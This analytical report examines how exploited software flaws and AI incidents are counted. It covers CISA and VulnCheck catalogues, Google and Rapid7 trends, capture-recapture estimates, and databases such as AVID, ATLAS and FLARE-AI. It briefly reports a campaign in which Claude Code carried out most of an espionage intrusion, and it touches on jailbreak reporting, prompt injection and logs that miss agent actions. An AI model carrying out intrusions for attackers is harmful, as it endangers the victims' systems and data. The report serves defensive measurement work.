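CVE-2026-5027, a flaw in Langflow, is not on CISA's list, although VulnCheck had seen attackers use it by 9 June. CISA was paying attention to Langflow, since six of the 11 flaws on the list are in that product. The lack of a remedy can't explain the omission either, because The Stack (2026) reported that the security company Tenable told Langflow's maintainers about the flaw in January and that version 1.9.0 fixed it. CISA may have wanted evidence from a real victim, or may not have reviewed the case.

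In early September, the copy of the CVE-2026-0769 record on GCVE still showed CISA's assessment from January, "Exploitation: none". The assessment may have been correct in January, but software reading the field in September would treat the flaw as unexploited.

SecurityWeek (2026) reported that by then VulnCheck had recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks through three Langflow flaws, including both of the missing ones. VulnCheck knew of only one exploited Langflow flaw from before 2026 and had seen reports of 11 more since. However, Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* (2026), published at about the same time, reported that VulnCheck had added six other Langflow flaws to its catalogue that year. The total reported for Langflow can therefore depend on which of VulnCheck's statements a journalist uses.

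### Exploited flaws in AI products

VulnCheck identified 28 flaws in AI products among the exploited flaws it added to its KEV catalogue in the first half of 2026. Besides Langflow and Ray, the products included Ollama, which runs language models on a user's own computer, and LiteLLM, which connects programs to many models. Expel instead started with flaws in AI products and reported evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them, so its figure is not directly comparable with VulnCheck's count.

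| Numerator | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck's 28 exploited flaws in AI products | 495 exploited flaws in all products | 5.7% |
| Expel's 33 flaws with "exploit evidence" | About 770 recorded flaws in ten AI products | 4.3% |
| The 9 of those 33 that CISA also lists | The same 770 | 1.2% |

The 4.2% is easy to misread because Expel prints it beside its larger total of 1,250 flaws from 50 vendors, and 33 out of 1,250 is only 2.6%. The published rate roughly fits the ten products Expel examined in detail, whose individual totals add up to 770.

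A bigger problem with the number 33 is that Expel seems to have selected a fixed number of flaws per product and then counted its own selection. It describes six flaws for Langflow and three, introduced as the "top three", for each of the other nine products. If it had described five flaws per product, the rate would have been higher without any more attacks.

Expel's "exploit evidence" also includes published sample attacks and high scores from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the likelihood of future attacks. For one flaw in Gradio, a library for building web pages around AI models, the only indicator listed besides the score is "Exploit available". The six Langflow flaws Expel selected include neither of the two that VulnCheck saw attackers use. The 4.2% therefore probably includes flaws that nobody has exploited and omits some that attackers have used.

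VulnCheck's 28 can't be compared directly with Google's better count of AI flaws. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that Google tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them in 2026. Dividing 28 by 1,500 gives about 1.9%, but the 28 cover six months and may include flaws from earlier years, while the 1,500 cover eight months and only new flaws. The two companies also have different lists of AI products.

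Half of the AI flaws that Google counted for 2026 were in tools for coordinating AI agents, such as Langflow and Flowise. Attackers may prefer these tools because they often store access keys and are designed to run code. But a product with many recorded flaws also gives attackers more to try and researchers more to watch for, so having many exploited flaws does not prove that it is the riskiest to use.

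### VulnCheck, Google and Rapid7

The sources disagree more about exploitation as a whole. VulnCheck's total rose by 10% in the first half of 2026. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) puts Google's average at 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026, a rise of 71%. *New Report* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, reports that newly exploited flaws held roughly steady at 40 in the second quarter, while disclosures of severe flaws doubled from a year earlier.

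| | VulnCheck | Google | Rapid7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | January–June | January–August | April–June |
| Exploited flaws | 495 | 141 | 40 |
| Average per month | 83 | 18 | 13 |
| Compared with | Previous six months | Average for 2025 | Apparently the same quarter of 2025 |
| Change | +10% | +71% | Roughly none |
| Flaws disclosed in earlier years | Included | Excluded | Not stated |
| Evidence accepted | Any public report, or the company's own sensors | Google's research and outside reports it trusts | Not stated |

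VulnCheck's and Google's growth rates differ mostly because they started from different levels. VulnCheck's 10% rise to 495 means that it added about 450 flaws in the previous six months, so its monthly average rose by 7.5, from 75 to 82.5. Google's monthly average also rose by 7.5, from 10.5 to 18, but that is an increase of about 71%. The equal increases are partly a coincidence, since the two companies did not count the same flaws or use the same baseline.

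Google and VulnCheck's different inclusion rules explain much of the difference in size between their totals. According to Greig (2026, *Google*), Google's total covers flaws that were both disclosed and exploited during the period. VulnCheck would also count a 2023 flaw that attackers first exploited in 2026. In VulnCheck's data, 148 of the 495 flaws had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of exploitation.

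Leaving out the old flaws would not make the two totals equal, however. In six months, VulnCheck found about 200 flaws that attackers had used within 31 days of publication, while Google found 141 in eight months with no such time limit. VulnCheck also draws on a wider range of sources. In the first half of 2026, 79 sources were the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw in its catalogue. Patchstack and Wordfence, which specialise in WordPress security, together supplied 90 of the 495 flaws, while CISA was first for only 19.

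Content management systems, such as WordPress and its plugins, made up a third of VulnCheck's total. VulnCheck links the increase in exploited flaws from 2024 onwards to WordPress security companies, which began assigning many more CVE numbers. Some of the growth therefore came from better recording. VulnCheck has also expanded its work as a CNA and published the CVE records for 34 of the flaws it then listed as exploited.

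Google's total is more selective. For its annual review of zero-days, Google Threat Intelligence Group combined its own research with reliable outside reporting. It warned that its figures might miss some zero-days and might change as people discovered past incidents. It probably applies similar standards to exploited flaws in general, which would favour attacks on large organisations, the kind its investigators see.

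Google also rates each flaw's danger on its own scale instead of CVSS. According to Markovic, attackers exploited 28 flaws that Google rated "High Risk" in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026. Subtracting these from the totals of 127 and 141 leaves 99 and 66 other flaws, or 8.25 a month in both periods. The whole increase in the monthly rate comes from flaws that Google considers high-risk. The same increase would be much harder to see in a catalogue with hundreds of WordPress plugins.

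Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month to 11, which accounts for less than half of the total rise. The rest comes from flaws that attackers first used after a fix was available, which rose from about 2.5 a month to seven. Google thinks attackers may now be using AI to compare software before and after a fix and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Its November report on the exploit_agent server described a system that did this, but one system can't show how much of the rise AI caused.

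Google's figures also have small inconsistencies. Its totals imply that the monthly rate rose 67%, from 10.6 flaws (127 in 12 months) to 17.6 (141 in eight months). ITPro's subheading gives the increase as "almost 100%", which doesn't match those totals.

Rapid7's result is the hardest to interpret because its summary does not explain how the company confirms exploitation. A quarterly count of 40 could easily vary by ten through chance alone, so a modest rise might not show, but a 71% increase probably would have. That increase may have come partly in July and August, which Rapid7's quarter does not cover, or in types of product that Rapid7 sees less often.

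### Recent flaws and the falling exploited share

VulnCheck also grouped exploited flaws into cohorts by the half-year in which their CVE records appeared. The cohorts make it easy to see right-censoring, the undercount of recent events.

Suppose attackers exploit 200 of each half-year's flaws within a month, another 100 by the end of the first year and another 100 later. A chart drawn after several years would show 400 exploited flaws for an early half-year but not much more than 200 for the newest. Exploitation would seem to have fallen by almost half, even though attackers had not changed their behaviour.

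One remedy is to compare flaws from different periods at the same age. VulnCheck counted those exploited within 31 days of publication and found roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in its 2024 figures and 194 in its 2025 figures, so early exploitation was nearly flat. The newest figure may still rise a little, since flaws published at the end of June had not reached 31 days when the half-year ended. VulnCheck warns that the unfinished bars in its chart will probably grow.

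Right-censoring also affects Google's figures, but it cannot explain the increase. Flaws disclosed in August 2026 had only days or weeks to be exploited before the count ended. Flaws from 2025 had more time on average, because that period lasted the full year. With equal time, the increase would probably have been larger.

VulnCheck's best-known ratio divides the number of flaws newly listed as exploited in a half-year, whatever their age, by the number of CVE records published in that half-year, so the two counts don't follow the same cohort of flaws. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. That fall does not by itself mean that software became about half as dangerous.

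The most recent change shows why that would be wrong. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, newly exploited flaws rose by 10% and CVE records by 45%:

new ratio ÷ old ratio = 1.10 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 0.76

Attackers were known to be using some 45 more flaws than in the previous half-year, so anyone responsible for the affected products had more urgent work. The ratio still fell by about a quarter because a larger number of other flaws had joined the list. Mosk's study of Project Glasswing found the same kind of dilution among the firms with access to Mythos Preview.

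During a surge in disclosures, the ratio of exploited to disclosed flaws falls further because attacks lag behind disclosure. New CVE records are added to the denominator immediately, but many attacks on those flaws will not count in the numerator until months or years later. If disclosures stopped growing, the ratio could rise just because these delayed attacks were now being counted.

The falling share still helps administrators decide what to fix first. If only one flaw in 70 is known to be exploited, treating every new record as an emergency will waste a lot of their time. But the share doesn't measure how much harm attackers did, because every exploited flaw counts the same, whether attackers used it against one company or, as in Ray's case, against hundreds of clusters.

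Markovic reports that Google puts the share of flaws exploited in 2026 at 0.23%, or one in 431. This is about a sixth of VulnCheck's figure because Google counts only exploited flaws that were disclosed in 2026 and recognises fewer cases of exploitation. Comparing VulnCheck's 2.7% for 2023 with Google's 0.23% for 2026 would therefore suggest a collapse in exploitation that neither company found.

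### How long attackers take

Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, has reported a mean time to exploitation of minus seven days, while VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 is 80 days, and these figures can both be right. A negative time means that attackers used a flaw before the event the analyst counts from, such as the release of a fix.

The time between disclosure and exploitation of Ray's missing login depends heavily on which dates are used. Its CVE record was published on 28 November 2023. Oligo's earliest evidence of an attack is from 5 September, 84 days earlier. The first cryptocurrency miner its researchers noticed dates from 21 February 2024, 85 days after publication, and Oligo announced the campaign on 26 March, 119 days after publication. A dataset could therefore list the flaw as −84, 85 or 119 days. A dataset that counts from the release of a patch would have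 no value for it.

Whether this flaw counts as a zero-day also depends on the definition. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts flaws that attackers used before a patch was publicly available, which would include this one. Greig defines zero-days as flaws exploited before the supplier knows about them, which would cover only the attacks that took place before Anyscale received the reports. Oligo's researchers told TechTarget that the flaw was not considered a zero-day.

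Means and medians also react differently to extreme cases. Suppose attackers first used five flaws at −400, 75, 80, 95 and 115 days:

mean = (−400 + 75 + 80 + 95 + 115) ÷ 5 = −7

median = 80

Attackers used four of the five flaws more than two months after the starting date, but the one early case makes the mean negative. This example is only an illustration, because Mandiant and VulnCheck also study different attacks. Mandiant investigates break-ins serious enough for someone to call in an incident response team, while VulnCheck includes old flaws in website plugins that attackers have only recently begun to use.

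VulnCheck's median hides a wide spread:

| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year | 148 | 30% |

An administrator who took 80 days to install fixes would be too late for about half of these flaws. Fixing flaws quickly is still useful despite the negative mean, because for three-quarters of them the first evidence of an attack came after publication. CISA guidance recommends fixing the most urgent flaws within three days, but even that leaves little margin in some cases. Attackers began using CVE-2026-1731, an AI-discovered flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, within four days of disclosure.

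The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, and VulnCheck concluded that exploitation was getting faster. However, the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%, which suggests the opposite.

The median can also fall because the mix of flaws has changed. Suppose attackers start using 60 old flaws after 300 days and 40 new ones after 20 days. The median is 300 days. If they use the same 60 old flaws and 80 new ones, the median drops to 20 days, although attackers are no quicker with either kind. Better detection would also shorten the recorded delay, since VulnCheck measures the time to the earliest evidence of an attack, and earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed.

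### Attacks on decoy servers

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The flaws had been exploited by that date only if attacks on decoys count as exploitation.

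There is a good argument that a break-in on a decoy counts as exploitation. VulnCheck's decoys, which it calls canaries, are real vulnerable systems, so a successful break-in proves that someone has a working exploit and is using it on a machine they have no permission to enter. If the decoy looks like an ordinary server, the attacker is probably also trying the exploit on servers that people use. Administrators need that warning before the first victim comes forward, and many victims never do.

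But an attack on a decoy does not harm a real organisation or show how many real servers are vulnerable. Some of the traffic may also come from researchers scanning the internet. It makes sense to list the PHP flaws as exploited from the first successful break-in, but counting security incidents with victims would need other evidence.

VulnCheck's first report of attacks on CVE-2026-0768, a third Langflow flaw, also relied on decoys. Security Affairs reported more than 50 detections in one morning, all on decoys in the UK and mostly from addresses in Russia. No public exploit code was known. The attackers searched for access keys, which suggests that they meant to break into real systems. The catalogue database GCVE (2026) then listed the flaw as exploited from 29 August, based on a public report to which another provider, Previdian, had assigned 70% confidence. If that report was VulnCheck's,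 the two entries are one piece of evidence and do not independently confirm the attacks.

VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws depends more on decoys for AI products than for software in general. Its decoys, called canaries, detected attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws it counted as exploited (12%), but on 10 of the 28 in AI products (36%). If the company set up decoys for more AI tools, its count of exploited AI flaws would probably rise even if attackers did nothing new. An analyst who relied on CISA's catalogue alone would miss 49 of the 61 flaws that the canaries detected attacks on.

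## How the sources differ and how they can be combined

Every source depends on somebody's choices. VulnCheck's count of exploited AI flaws depends partly on where it puts its decoys. Bug hunters choose which products to examine, CNAs decide which flaws get a CVE number, editors choose which newspapers to read, and a company's lawyers decide whether an event meets a legal threshold.

| Source | Unit counted | Date recorded | What gets an event in | Usual delay | Main omission | Trend question it can answer |
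|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE records | A flaw in a product | Reservation and publication of the record | A CNA accepts the flaw | Days after disclosure, often years after the flaw arose | Silent fixes, many flaws in hosted services and models | Are people disclosing more flaws in these products? |
| KEV catalogues | A flaw with evidence of exploitation | Listing, sometimes first evidence | The catalogue accepts the evidence | Median of 80 days from CVE publication to first evidence (VulnCheck, early 2026) | Unnoticed attacks, number of victims | Are attackers known to be using more flaws? |
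| Research papers | A tested attack | Preprint or conference | Researchers publish a result | Months | Whether anyone used the attack | What kinds of attack are possible? |
| Company threat reports | A case the company selects | Publication, sometimes detection | The company notices and decides to publish | Two to nine months in Anthropic's reports | Routine cases, activity on other companies' models | What new methods are attackers trying? |
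| Press-based databases | A reported event | Event and entry | Press coverage, then a decision by an editor or software | Median of 117 days from harm to listing | Events that never reach the press, including many intrusions | Is the press reporting more harm of this kind? |
| Legal reports | An event above a legal threshold | Incident and report | The company decides that the law applies | Hours or days for officials, up to a year or more for the public | Events below the threshold, most details | Are companies reporting more events under the same law? |

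Readers can use a source to answer the question in the last column only while its way of collecting records stays the same. After a new CNA, a new set of decoys or a switch from keyword searches to a language model, the counts are no longer directly comparable with earlier ones, even if a chart joins them in one line.

Counts from these sources can't be added together to give a total, because a single campaign can produce a CVE record, a KEV listing, a threat report and 40 press stories. The sources are more useful when each answers a different part of a question. For example, to find out whether attackers use the flaws that AI discovers, an analyst needs to match discovery credits in CVE records with evidence of attacks in a KEV catalogue for the same flaws. Before treating two sources as confirmation of each other, it is worth checking whether one included the event only because the other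 did.

### Estimating missing events from two lists

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to count animals they cannot see. They catch some frogs in a pond, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If a fifth of the new catch have marks, the earlier catch probably contained about a fifth of the frogs in the pond. For incidents, each list is a catch, and an incident on both lists is a marked frog caught again:

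estimated total = size of list A × size of list B ÷ number on both

Suppose journalists have reported 200 incidents, security companies have reported 150, and 30 incidents are on both lists. The journalists' list includes 30 of the companies' 150 incidents, or 20%. If it also includes 20% of all incidents, the total is 200 ÷ 0.2 = 1,000. The two lists together contain 320 different incidents, so about 680 are on neither.

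The estimate is sensitive to the number of shared incidents. It would be 1,500 with 20 shared incidents instead of 30, and 750 with 40. Statisticians often use a version that corrects for small samples, (201 × 151 ÷ 31) − 1, which gives 978 here.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which deals with deaths in the Gaza war, sets out the four assumptions behind the simple formula. The population does not change between the two catches, every member has the same chance of capture (and that chance is not zero), the lists are independent, and nobody makes mistakes when matching them. Here is what happens to the example when some of these fail:

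| Situation | List sizes | On both | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four assumptions hold | 200 and 150 | 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The companies' list copies 60 more incidents from the press list | 200 and 210 | 90 | 467 | 1,000 |
| An analyst fails to match ten of the shared incidents | 200 and 150 | 20 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| The companies' list gains 50 false entries | 200 and 200 | 30 | 1,333 | 1,000 |
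| Another 500 incidents cannot enter either list | 200 and 150 | 30 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

Copying is common in security records. VulnCheck accepts any public report of exploitation, so its catalogue should include everything on CISA's list. The formula would then return the size of VulnCheck's own catalogue and suggest that no exploited flaws were missing from it.

False entries have the opposite effect. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper about a computer-checked proof, describes this problem in ecology for comparison. When ecologists identify animals from genetic samples, an error in reading a sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody ever catches again, which makes the population look larger. An invented flaw in one vulnerability database would likewise make the total number of flaws look larger, unless the other database copied it.

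The last row of the table is the most troublesome because the two lists contain no sign of the problem. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on a private computer and the victim never notices the theft, neither a journalist nor a security company can record the attack.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor are the obvious pair of lists to try for estimating the total number of incidents from their overlap. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) put them at 1,460 and 9,218 incidents, respectively, and think their sources overlap substantially. A story in a large newspaper is likely to enter both, which would make the estimate too low, but unmatched duplicates and trend stories in the OECD monitor would make it too high. The estimate alone would not show which error was larger. When the researchers searched the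 monitor for 2025 cases in the United States in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm, they found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and trend stories. Allmendinger and colleagues matched both databases with AIAAIC, but all three collections still miss events that nobody reports.

### Uses of the method on software flaws

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a program. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* illustrates the method with two groups that search the same product independently. The larger the share of bugs that both groups find, the fewer are left to find.

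In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) proposed applying capture-recapture to security flaws to answer Bruce Schneier's question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. The answer matters because fixing one of six flaws makes a product noticeably safer, while fixing one of 6,000 makes no detectable difference. Geer knew of nobody who had used the method to estimate undiscovered zero-days, and suggested hiring three or more independent teams to attack the same target. The same question came up a decade later in Mosk's study of Project Glasswing.

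Two later related studies estimate flaws rather than attacks. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used the chance that a second person finds the same flaw to measure how hard flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers are to discover. A 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima estimates how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is, by having the model examine the code from several angles and treating each angle as a catch. Mengesha and colleagues cite work on capture-recapture in epidemiology but do not apply the method to AI incidents.

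Geer also described a method that needs only one list. For example, a biologist removes 78 frogs from a pond on one day and, with the same effort, 57 on another. If each hunt catches the same share of the frogs present, then 78 ÷ N = 57 ÷ (N − 78), so the pond originally held about 290. Security patches also remove flaws, so a steady stream of patches over the years would suggest that flaws are dense. But the method requires constant effort, and effort was not constant in 2026. Epoch AI's count of serious flaws rose from about 1,550 in June to about 2,500 in July, and the formula gives a negative number of flaws for those counts.

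*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture where the true number of actions was known. Two programs replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while a separate ledger counted every action. Theodoro shut down and restarted the relays that carried log records, so some actions never reached a log. The estimate compared the surviving logs with a record of what the agents had left behind, such as changed data and sent messages. Its 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 90%.

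When the interval was calculated from only two kinds of log, which had lost records in the same outages, it contained the true count in ten of the 277 runs. In a separate simulation, logs were a fifth more likely to lose an action that had also left no visible trace. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so nothing indicated the error.

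Two press-based databases both miss an event if no journalist writes about it, so comparing them is a poor way to estimate how many events went unrecorded. It would be better to compare press reports with the confidential reports that companies send to a regulator. Outsiders can't match the two because the regulator publishes only anonymous totals, but the regulator could do the matching itself and publish the size of each list and of the overlap. Researchers could then estimate how many intrusions both lists missed without learning any company's secrets, though the estimate would still leave out intrusions that nobody noticed.

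### A timeline entry

Matching also requires databases to describe events in comparable ways, and they often don't. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared AIAAIC with the AI Incident Database and found that they differ in scope and data structure. The OECD entry *AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerabilities Leads to Cybersecurity Breaches in 2026* (2026) covers both a rise in discovered flaws and the intrusion at Hugging Face, so it doesn't correspond to any single event.

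A usable timeline would have one entry per event, linked to every record that mentions the event. Flaws would have their own entries, because a flaw such as EchoLeak may not have been used in any known attack. The table shows the necessary fields, filled in for the espionage campaign that used Claude Code.

| Field | What to record | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One attack, or one campaign by the same attackers | Intrusions by the group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, with about 30 targets and "a handful" of successes |
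| Type | Attack on an AI system, attack carried out with AI, or flaw found by AI | Attack carried out with AI |
| Occurrence | First and last known dates, and how exact they are | Start not public, under way by mid-September 2025 |
| Discovery | Date, and who noticed | Mid-September 2025, Anthropic |
| Disclosure | First public account | 13 November 2025 |
| Entry | Date each database added the event | AI Incident Database: between November 2025 and January 2026 |
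| AI's role | What the AI did and what people did | Claude mapped systems, looked for weaknesses and prepared exploits. People chose targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic put Claude's share at 80–90%. |
| Evidence grade | One grade for the event and one for AI's role | Single-source for both |
| Current status | Status, date of the last change, and reason | Standing. Anthropic corrected the rate of requests on 14 November 2025 and described the victims further about seven months later. |
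| Links | Each related record, and how it relates to the event | Database entry and press stories: derived from Anthropic's report. Later study of banned accounts: same company. Independent accounts: none linked. |

Four evidence grades would cover most cases:

- **Independent:** two parties with separate evidence agree. The hotel Wi-Fi intrusions that both Microsoft and Anthropic described would qualify, but AI's role in them would not.
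- **Checkable:** one party has published enough for others to test the claim, such as working code or indicators of compromise.
- **Single-source:** one party has direct evidence but has not published it.
- **Inferred:** the claim rests on indirect signs. Google's unnamed zero-day exploit gets this grade for AI's role, because Google judged it from the script.

The links matter as much as the grade because, without them, a reader who found the espionage campaign in the AI Incident Database, a newspaper and a conference paper might think that three sources had confirmed it. The links also let an analyst chart the same entries by date of occurrence or disclosure, leave out inferred cases, and check whether the trend still holds.

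Editors would still disagree about some grades, so they should grade the same sample independently and publish how often they agree. The entries also need regular maintenance. Judging by its numbering, the AI Incident Database added 109 incidents from February to April 2026, and Atherton reports 148 from May to July. Tracing where each story came from would take the database's editors much longer than attaching another article to an entry.

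### Rates need a denominator

Even a complete timeline would not show whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm.

The data on self-driving cars is unusually good because US regulators require companies to report crashes. Companies reported 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose from roughly 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The researchers estimated the 2025 distance partly by extrapolating from one company's announcements.

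The researchers also tried to calculate a rate for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies, but gave up. Verizon's annual reports on data breaches show 927 confirmed breaches in finance and insurance in one year and 1,300 in the next. Breaches at organisations known to be large fell from 117 to 50, but most victims were of unknown size. No source separated breaches by AI involvement or counted failed attacks. The researchers classed the trend as "unclassifiable", which is more useful than a precise-looking rate based on guesses.

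The right denominator depends on the question. For attacks on a product, it is the number of systems that attackers could reach. Internet scans provide this for some software, though they miss systems on private networks and include decoys. Uncertainty about this number can make it unclear whether the risk to each system rose or fell. For example, Oligo's report on the second Ray campaign does not make clear whether the number of exposed servers had grown tenfold or roughly 50-fold. If attackers had broken into 20 times as many servers as in the first campaign, the risk to each server would have doubled with tenfold growth but fallen by 60% with 50-fold growth.

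For chatbot misuse, the denominator is usage. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues. But user counts are a poor denominator for prompt injection, because the risk is much higher when an assistant reads strangers' emails and can open private files than when someone asks it for recipes. A better denominator would be the number of assistants with both kinds of access, or the number of outside documents they process, but companies rarely publish either.

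Vulnerability counts should come with a measure of search effort, such as hours of expert time, computing used for scans or lines of code examined. Even repeating the same scan can raise the count. Snyk (2026), which sells a code scanner, ran Claude five times on the same code with the same instructions. Of 161 findings outside the company's own reference list, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. Some of the 80 may be false alarms, but a team that runs the model five times will report more than a team that runs it once.

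Without such data, the age of the flaws offers an indirect clue. *SoK*, the review of language models in vulnerability research, found that people were reporting severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Recent carelessness can't have caused bugs that old, so the increase is good evidence of more or better searching, although the figure covers only bugs whose age is known.

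Press-based databases need a measure of reporting effort. By spring 2026, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. If it published the number of submissions each month, outsiders could see whether a rise in recorded incidents followed a rise in submissions. A burst of news coverage would raise both, so the volume of AI news would be a useful second measure.

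Sometimes a share can't be calculated because the numerator is missing. Incidents confirm that attackers have used AI agents, but according to *SoK*, no source yet attributes a measurable share of intrusions to them.

### FLARE-AI, AVID and MITRE ATLAS

FLARE-AI, one of several projects that try to collect what the established records miss, focuses on how flaws are reported. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may have to fill in five different forms, because the companies rarely pass reports on to each other. In the *FLARE-AI* survey of 12 reporting systems, the forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports.

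FLARE-AI provides a single reporting form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. Reporters state early on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously, which separates incidents from vulnerabilities. They can send the same machine-readable report to several developers, coordinators and databases. The form's designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and several of the intended recipients have committed to connecting their systems to it.

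FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which protects reporters and avoids creating a target for attackers. It also leaves no total to publish, and the paper gives no usage figures beyond tests of early prototypes. One report sent to five organisations could become five database entries. A shared identifier would let analysts merge them, but the overlap could not be used for capture-recapture, because the same person would have put the flaw on every list.

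The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has grown greatly, judging by its report numbers. Krawczyk and colleagues found ten reports on its site in their review, published in March 2026. By mid-March, the report numbers on AVID's own list for 2026 went up to 709. The database now covers only general-purpose AI, such as language models, and the tools and applications built on it. Majumdar writes in *What's New in AVID* that the relaunch added 277 reports from CVE records, automated tests, collections of jailbreaks and public contributions.

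A chart of these reports would mostly show AVID's imports:

- The first 58 reports numbered for 2026 are copies of CVE records, with dates from September 2024 to April 2025.
- A single model accounts for 75 consecutive reports dated 17 March 2026, one for each test that an automated scanner called garak ran on it.
- The list has 25 reports for 2025, while Krawczyk and colleagues had counted two. The other 23 are benchmark results dated May 2025, so they are probably backfill.

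AVID has not added any entries to its separate list of vulnerabilities since 2023. Majumdar explains that the field has no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability, so new submissions remain "reports" for now. This is sensible, but it means readers cannot tell how many distinct flaws AVID's reports describe. AVID is better suited to the narrower question of whether a known trick works on a particular model. It records jailbreaks that would rarely get a CVE number, often with test results for specific models.

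MITRE's ATLAS supplements its catalogue of attack techniques with case studies. These are detailed examples, not a complete record of attacks, and some describe demonstrations by researchers. According to AVID, ATLAS concentrates on deliberate attacks, while AVID also includes unintentional failures. The attack on Proofpoint's email filter has an ATLAS case study, an AVID vulnerability entry and a CVE record, although no criminal is known to have used it.

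Counts based on ATLAS vary widely. Krawczyk and colleagues cite one study that found 89 real-world attack scenarios in ATLAS and the AI Incident Database combined, and another that analysed 500 attacks from a dataset with ATLAS in its name. The two figures can't refer to the same kind of event, and 89 is the more plausible number of documented cases.

MITRE also runs an incident-sharing scheme through ATLAS, which could record attacks that companies would never announce. Its form has 53 fields, 15 of them required, and a small company in the middle of an attack may not have time to complete it. *FLARE-AI*'s survey found that the scheme shares reports with other organisations but not with the public, so outsiders cannot see how many it has received or whether the number is rising. MITRE could publish quarterly totals by type of attack and say how many of the incidents had already appeared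 in the press. If most had not, that would be the clearest available evidence of how much the public databases miss.
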